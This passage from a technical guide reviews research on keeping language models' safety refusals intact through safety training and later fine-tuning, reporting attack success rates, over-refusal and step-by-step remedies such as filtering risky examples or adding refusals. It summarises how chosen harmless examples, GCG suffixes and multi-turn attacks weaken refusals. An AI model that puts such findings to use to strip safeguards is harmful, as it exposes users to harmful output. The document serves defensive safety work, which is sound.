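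Some tests can't show a loss because the model already does no better than guessing. Manacá scored between 19% and 25% on three Brazilian exams both before and after safety training, and guessing would score about 25%. Its score for following instructions fell from 27.8% to 22.2%, but those figures would fit a test of only 36 prompts, which would mean it went from ten correct to eight.

These patterns can help a developer find the cause:

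| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice scores hold, written answers get worse | Refusals or a change of style | Count the refusals and score only the answered questions |
| Mathematics gets worse with few refusals | Weaker or shorter reasoning | Read the working and compare its length |
| Multiple-choice scores fall even when the model only rates the options | Lost knowledge | Repeat with other wordings and compare subjects |
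| Scores are near guessing throughout | The test is too hard | Use an easier test |

Harmless data can protect general ability while weakening refusals. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, measured safety, over-refusal and reasoning side by side. Their own method lets the model look up safety rules when it decides it needs them. It trains on about 3,500 examples, with five borderline requests for every two harmful ones, and then uses reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

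| Training | Safe answers | Over-refusal | Over-refusal without OR-Bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 90.2% | 22.0% | 11.7% | 79.5% |
| STAR-1 plus harmless examples | 83.1% | 18.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% |
| Rule lookup, SFT only | 96.0% | 16.3% | 8.6% | 78.6% |
| Rule lookup, SFT and reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 79.1% |

Adding harmless examples to STAR-1 reduced over-refusal by 4 points but also lowered the share of safe answers by 7 points. Rule lookup did better on both measures, with a similar reasoning score. However, the borderline requests used to train rule lookup came from OR-Bench, which also supplied one of the tests, so the fourth column is a fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard supplied rewards during training and also scored the results, which probably inflates the scores in the last row. Learning to reason about safety did not improve general reasoning.

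### Searching for a mixture

The choice of dataset can matter as much as the ratio. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added random examples from three safety datasets to the task data for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Some combinations made the models much safer, but others made them less safe. A search for the right ratio should therefore begin with a dataset whose answers and labels people have checked.

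A single run is also a weak basis for choosing between similar mixtures. Four Qwen2.5-3B runs on the Arabic mixture with 5% refusals, whose labels differ only in the order of examples in the file, gave values of B from 22.6% to 26.0%. Zbib and colleagues selected the run with the lowest value. They then repeated each model's selected configuration with two more random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. Across each model's three runs, the standard deviation was at most 0.57 points for B and 1.10 for H. Fanar, which had barely reached the 90% target for H in the first run, missed it in one of its three runs.

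For a model of 1 to 3 billion parameters, a developer could search like this:

1. **Set the target and divide the test requests.** Use one part to compare mixtures and keep the other for the end. Choosing the best of many runs on a test makes its score on that test look too good.
2. **Fix the number of refusals.** With 500 refusals, try 500, 2,500 and 9,500 general examples, each with 0, 250 and 500 borderline requests. That makes nine runs.
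3. **Measure B and H after every 100 refusals.** If B climbs quickly while H is already near its ceiling, stop the run and keep an earlier checkpoint.
4. **Drop the clear losers.** Discard a mixture if another has a higher H and a lower B on both borderline and ordinary requests.
5. **Vary the number of refusals.** Train the best mixture again with 250 and 1,000 refusals, keeping the proportions the same. This shows whether the model needs more refusals or a different ratio.
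6. **Repeat the best two or three with at least three new seeds.** Reshuffle the data each time, leave the original winning run out of the average, and prefer a mixture that meets the target in every run.
7. **Check the costs.** Measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, counting refusals separately. Have a second judge label the answers, and test every language and script that users write in.
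8. **Run the reserved test once.** If the chosen mixture misses the target, collect new test requests before searching again.

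## Preserving refusals when the model is fine-tuned again

People who build products on small models often fine-tune them again, for example to answer questions about one make of car. This can undo refusals even if every new example is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues found that training on Alpaca or Dolly, two sets of everyday instructions and answers, was enough to weaken a model's refusals.

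Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson found in 2024 that some harmless examples weaken a model's refusals far more than others when it is fine-tuned on them. Training on 100 selected examples raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones, as recounted in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions.

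In the SafeLM experiments, fine-tuning small models on school mathematics also weakened their refusals. Safety pretraining reduced this loss but did not prevent it.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Fine-tuned models still seem to recognise harmful requests. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable, but the activations for harmful requests had moved closer to those seen when the model complies. This is probably because nearly every example in an ordinary dataset shows the model doing what the user asked.

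Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that the damage is in the last layers, which turn the model's recognition of harm into a refusal. They copied the final layer's activations at the start of an answer from a Llama-3.1-8B model into its fine-tuned version, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would restore most of the preference wherever in the model the damage began.

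The ease of restoring refusals is better evidence that fine-tuned models retain some of what they learned about harm. Guo and colleagues broke the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by fine-tuning them on 100 Alpaca examples, then brought the attack success rate back to 0% by training on 10 safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. So few examples could hardly have taught the models what is harmful from scratch. However, the main results don't include over-refusal, so the repaired models may also have refused harmless requests.

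The same experiments tested the idea that a few conflicting examples cause the damage. An example conflicts with safety if its gradient, the change it would make to the model's parameters, resembles the gradient of a harmful example. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to about 76%. Training on the 100 least conflicting examples still raised it to 52.7% or 66.7%, depending on the method used to rank them.

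These runs used harsh settings. Guo and colleagues updated every parameter and went through the data five times, and Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices. Llama's ASR was then only 2.4% after 100 examples but rose to 44.8% after 5,000. Qwen's was 4.5% after 100 examples and 9.1% after 5,000.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects safety. In the DataRx experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that a tenfold higher rate made models of 7 and 8 billion parameters much less safe on most tasks. The higher rate also tended to improve task accuracy, so a user who chooses settings by accuracy alone may pick less safe ones.

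### Removing the examples that do the damage

DataShield scores each training example by how far it would push the model towards compliance:

1. Take 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Subtract the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers. The result is a compliance direction, v.
2. Use the layer that best separates the two kinds of answer, and scale v to a length of 1.
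3. For each training example, calculate

   score = [h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v

   where h is the average activation over an answer. The dot means that only movement along v counts.
4. Remove the 20% of examples with the highest scores.

Generating the model's own answer to every request would be slow, so the team uses the activation at the end of the request instead. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics processor.

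In Dolly, the highest-scoring examples tend to have long answers to open questions or requests for ideas. The lowest-scoring ones mostly involve classification, information extraction or questions about a supplied passage. One high-scoring example is less innocent and explains how to fake a fever to get out of school.

The next table shows ASR on DirectHarm4 after LoRA training on 10,000 examples, or on the 8,000 left after filtering.

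| Model and task data | Before fine-tuning | All examples | Highest-scoring 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

Training on less data doesn't explain DataShield's improvement. When the team removed 20% of Alpaca using an older gradient-based score, Llama-3.1-8B still had an attack success rate of 58.3%. But even with DataShield, in three of the four cases the model was about three or four times as likely to give a harmful answer after fine-tuning as before.

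Zhang and colleagues report neither task accuracy nor over-refusal for the filtered models. Task accuracy matters because filtering would remove the examples most useful to a product that has to write long, open-ended answers. Over-refusal matters because it could explain why training Llama-3.1-8B on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples lowered its ASR to 0.75%, well below its original 11%. The model may have become reluctant to answer anything sensitive rather than safer.

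Ordinary data checks can't replace these methods. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports that filters for text quality can pass data that weakens safety. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) similarly reports that content moderation passed chat examples that made models behave worse on a test of misalignment. Developers therefore have to test the fine-tuned model even when the data looks clean.

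### Removal in models below 5 billion parameters

Only two of the studies of these remedies cited here include small models, and both remove examples. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with a different method, uses three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to find the main directions in which activations vary for unsafe answers, and separately for safe ones. An example's risk is the share of its activation along the unsafe directions minus the share along the safe ones, averaged over the three models. The scoring doesn't use the small model, so a developer can reuse the filtered data for other models.

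After LoRA training on Dolly, Qwen3-4B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 42.5% on HarmBench. Removing the riskiest 20% of examples lowered this to 16.1%, while removing a random 20% lowered it only to 34.8%. The general usefulness score hardly changed (63.8% without filtering and 63.4% with it). The comparison doesn't include Qwen3-4B's ASR before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the original safety the filter preserved.

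Wu and colleagues also tried keeping every example but excluding the riskiest parts of the answers from the training loss. For Qwen3-4B on Dolly, this worked less well on HarmBench (22.6%) and slightly better on another test.

Reddy and colleagues worked with even smaller models and much more data. They compared the gradient of each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 with the gradients of unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, then removed the 20% whose gradients matched most closely. Computing the gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about an hour on eight data-centre graphics processors. The table gives ASR under GCG, the attack that adds an optimised suffix, and over-refusal on OR-Bench, each averaged over three runs.

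| Model | ASR: all data | ASR: random 20% removed | ASR: closest 20% removed | Over-refusal: all data | Over-refusal: closest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% | 70.9% | 67.1% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% | 49.5% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 68.6% | 66.5% |

The filter made every model safer under this attack. Over-refusal, already very high, did not clearly change, and general ability changed little. Under an attack that spreads the harmful request over several turns, the attack success rate fell by only 3 to 7 points.

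The results for the two Llama models provide no evidence that removal helps small models more than large ones. The attack success rate under GCG fell by about 20% in relative terms for the 1-billion-parameter model and by 40% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

The filter also removed about 40% of the WildJailbreak examples in Tulu 3, including some plain refusals. Reddy and colleagues don't report testing a version that exempts safety examples people have checked. Their experiment covers general training on a large mixture that already contains safety data, so a user who adapts a finished model with a few thousand examples may get a different result.

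### Adding refusals by behaviour and category

The alternative is to keep the task data and add safety examples. All the experiments below on adding safety examples used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that refusals of harmful requests gave the most protection of the four types of safety example they tested. They used a classifier to sort examples into the four types: refusing a harmful request, answering one safely, refusing a harmless request, and answering a harmless one. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time to ordinary training data.

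Their behaviour-aware sampling keeps only those refusals, has a language model label each one with a category of harm, and samples equally from each category. The team trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 examples from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on the jailbreaks in SALAD-Bench.

| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced by category | Refusals only, balanced by category |
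|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Selecting examples improves the result by about 7 points with 100 or 150 examples, but by less than one point with 500 or more. If good refusals are easy to obtain, adding more of them helps more than choosing them carefully, but only up to a point. Pham and colleagues found that too many safety examples made the model reject harmless requests.

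The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% more data. That reduction matches the result for 100 examples chosen by a related selection rule, which lowered the average harm score from 2.37 to 1.39. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, ten times the share given in the abstract.

### DataRx and the trouble with BeaverTails

DataRx selects refusals that a particular model lacks, whereas behaviour-aware sampling would choose the same refusals for every model. Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea behind DataRx by dividing harmful requests into those a model already refused and those it answered harmfully. They used the same one-sentence refusal as the training answer to every request. For all three models they tested, training on the requests the model had answered harmfully gave a lower ASR than training on those it already refused.

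DataRx turns this division into a continuous score. For each layer of the model, the team averages the final activations for 100 refusals and for 100 harmful answers. An answer's refusal score is

R = average over layers of [cos(h, refusal average) − cos(h, harmful average)]

where h is the activation at the end of the answer, and cos is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. Each safety example then gets the score

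R(answer in the dataset) − R(model's own answer)

For a request about defacing Mount Rushmore, the refusal in the dataset scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, a gap of 0.24. When a model already refuses a request, the gap is close to zero or negative, so the example ranks low.

The team added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They trained each model separately on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, programming and translation. The safety examples came from BeaverTails or Nvidia's Aegis dataset. The figures are ASR averaged over three tests and the seven tasks.

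| Safety examples added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by category | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, refusals balanced by category | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

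Adding random BeaverTails examples was much worse than adding nothing, but adding examples that DataRx selected from BeaverTails helped modestly. For Llama and Mistral, choosing the better dataset mattered more, as random Aegis examples beat DataRx's selection from BeaverTails. (Another table in the paper gives 17.2% instead of 13.7% for Llama with DataRx's BeaverTails selection, which doesn't change the ranking.) Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about 2 points.

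Mistral remained unsafe with every method. Its refusals were already weak before any fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 65.5% on DirectHarm4. A few dozen examples can help preserve refusals, but they can't be expected to supply safety training that a model never had.

Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples in BeaverTails for safety data making a model less safe. In one example, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe answer starts to explain how to get a friend to eat one. This explanation fits the crowdworkers' disagreements over which answers were safe, but a single printed example doesn't show how common such errors are.

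The type of answer probably matters as well as its label. DataRx and the category-balanced method both select only from refusals. For Llama, restricting the choice to refusals and balancing the categories together account for about 31 of the 45 points between random choice and DataRx. Selecting the longest answers also worked very badly with Aegis, where it gave Llama an ASR of 53.7%. A long answer to a harmful request can be correctly labelled safe and still teach the model to start helping. Developers who use BeaverTails should therefore keep only the answers that are refusals, or keep the requests and write new answers.

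Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data during training on school mathematics, and plotted ASR against over-refusal on XSTest. Over-refusal generally rose as ASR fell. Adding more randomly selected BeaverTails data made the models less safe, while a small amount of Aegis data lowered ASR sharply. Further Aegis examples sometimes raised ASR again, perhaps because the models learned narrow patterns from them.

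### Letting the model write its own safety data

The best examples for preserving a model's refusals might be those its developer originally used, but few developers publish them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model generate a replacement, a technique called generative replay:

1. Prompt the model to write requests about chosen safety subjects, then have it answer them.
2. Remove near-duplicates, irrelevant requests and text that is unusually predictable or unpredictable.
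3. Use a guard model to find unsafe answers, and rewrite them as safe ones.
4. Make these examples 10% of the fine-tuning data, with equal numbers of rewritten and originally safe answers if there are enough.

That would mean 800 safety examples out of 8,000 training examples in total, ten times DataRx's budget. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over five tasks and four safety tests.

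| Safety data, 10% of the mixture | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 6.3% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| BeaverTails | 14.0% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| Aegis | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Generative replay | 0.5% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 13.7% |

BeaverTails again seriously damaged three of the four models, this time in different tests by a different research team. Of the four, only OLMo's original safety data is public, and using it gave 0.6% harmful answers, about the same as generative replay.

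For Llama, rewriting unsafe answers reduced harmful output far more than replay alone. Replaying unedited examples lowered the share of harmful answers only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Dropping the unsafe answers after applying the other filters lowered it to 5.0%, while rewriting them instead lowered it to 0.6%. As with DataRx, the most useful examples were requests that the model had got wrong.

A larger share of safety data was not better here either. After mathematics training, 0.9% of Llama's answers on WildJailbreak were harmful with a 10% share of safety data, and 8.1% were harmful with a 30% share. Most task scores changed by less than a point, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a common-sense test and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. The main results don't cover over-refusal.

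The two methods also work together. When Zhang and colleagues used DataRx instead of random choice to select examples made by generative replay, average ASR fell from 12.0% to 3.4% for Llama and from 10.0% to 4.7% for Qwen, but only from 53.7% to 50.3% for Mistral.

### Removal or addition?

For models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, adding good refusals looks like a better first choice than DataShield. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had average attack success rates (ASRs) of about 7% and 9% on the three tests used for DataRx. With 1% of well-chosen Aegis examples, both ended below those levels, whereas DataShield usually left ASR well above where it started. The comparison is indirect because DataShield's experiments used general instructions and DataRx's used narrower tasks.

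For small models, only removing examples from the fine-tuning data has been tested, not adding refusals to it. Adding refusals should work too, since small models can learn to refuse from a few hundred examples, but the added data should also include borderline requests with helpful answers to limit over-refusal.

A developer can compare the remedies on the actual model and task:

1. Before training, set aside task examples as well as the usual test requests, with one part for comparing remedies and another for a final test.
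2. Measure H, B, ASR and task accuracy on the original model.
3. Fine-tune on the task data alone, preferably with LoRA and the lowest learning rate that gives acceptable accuracy. Measure again. If refusals have survived, including under jailbreaks, no remedy is needed.
4. Otherwise, find harmful requests that the model fails and write refusals for them. Add these at 1% of the task data, with an equal number of borderline requests, and train again from the original model.
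5. In a separate run, remove the riskiest 20% of the task examples. Remove a random 20% in another run, to check that the scores do better than chance.
6. Choose the version that meets the target for H and B with the least loss of task accuracy, and confirm the choice with new seeds and the final test.
7. Repeat the measurements whenever the task data or the training settings change.
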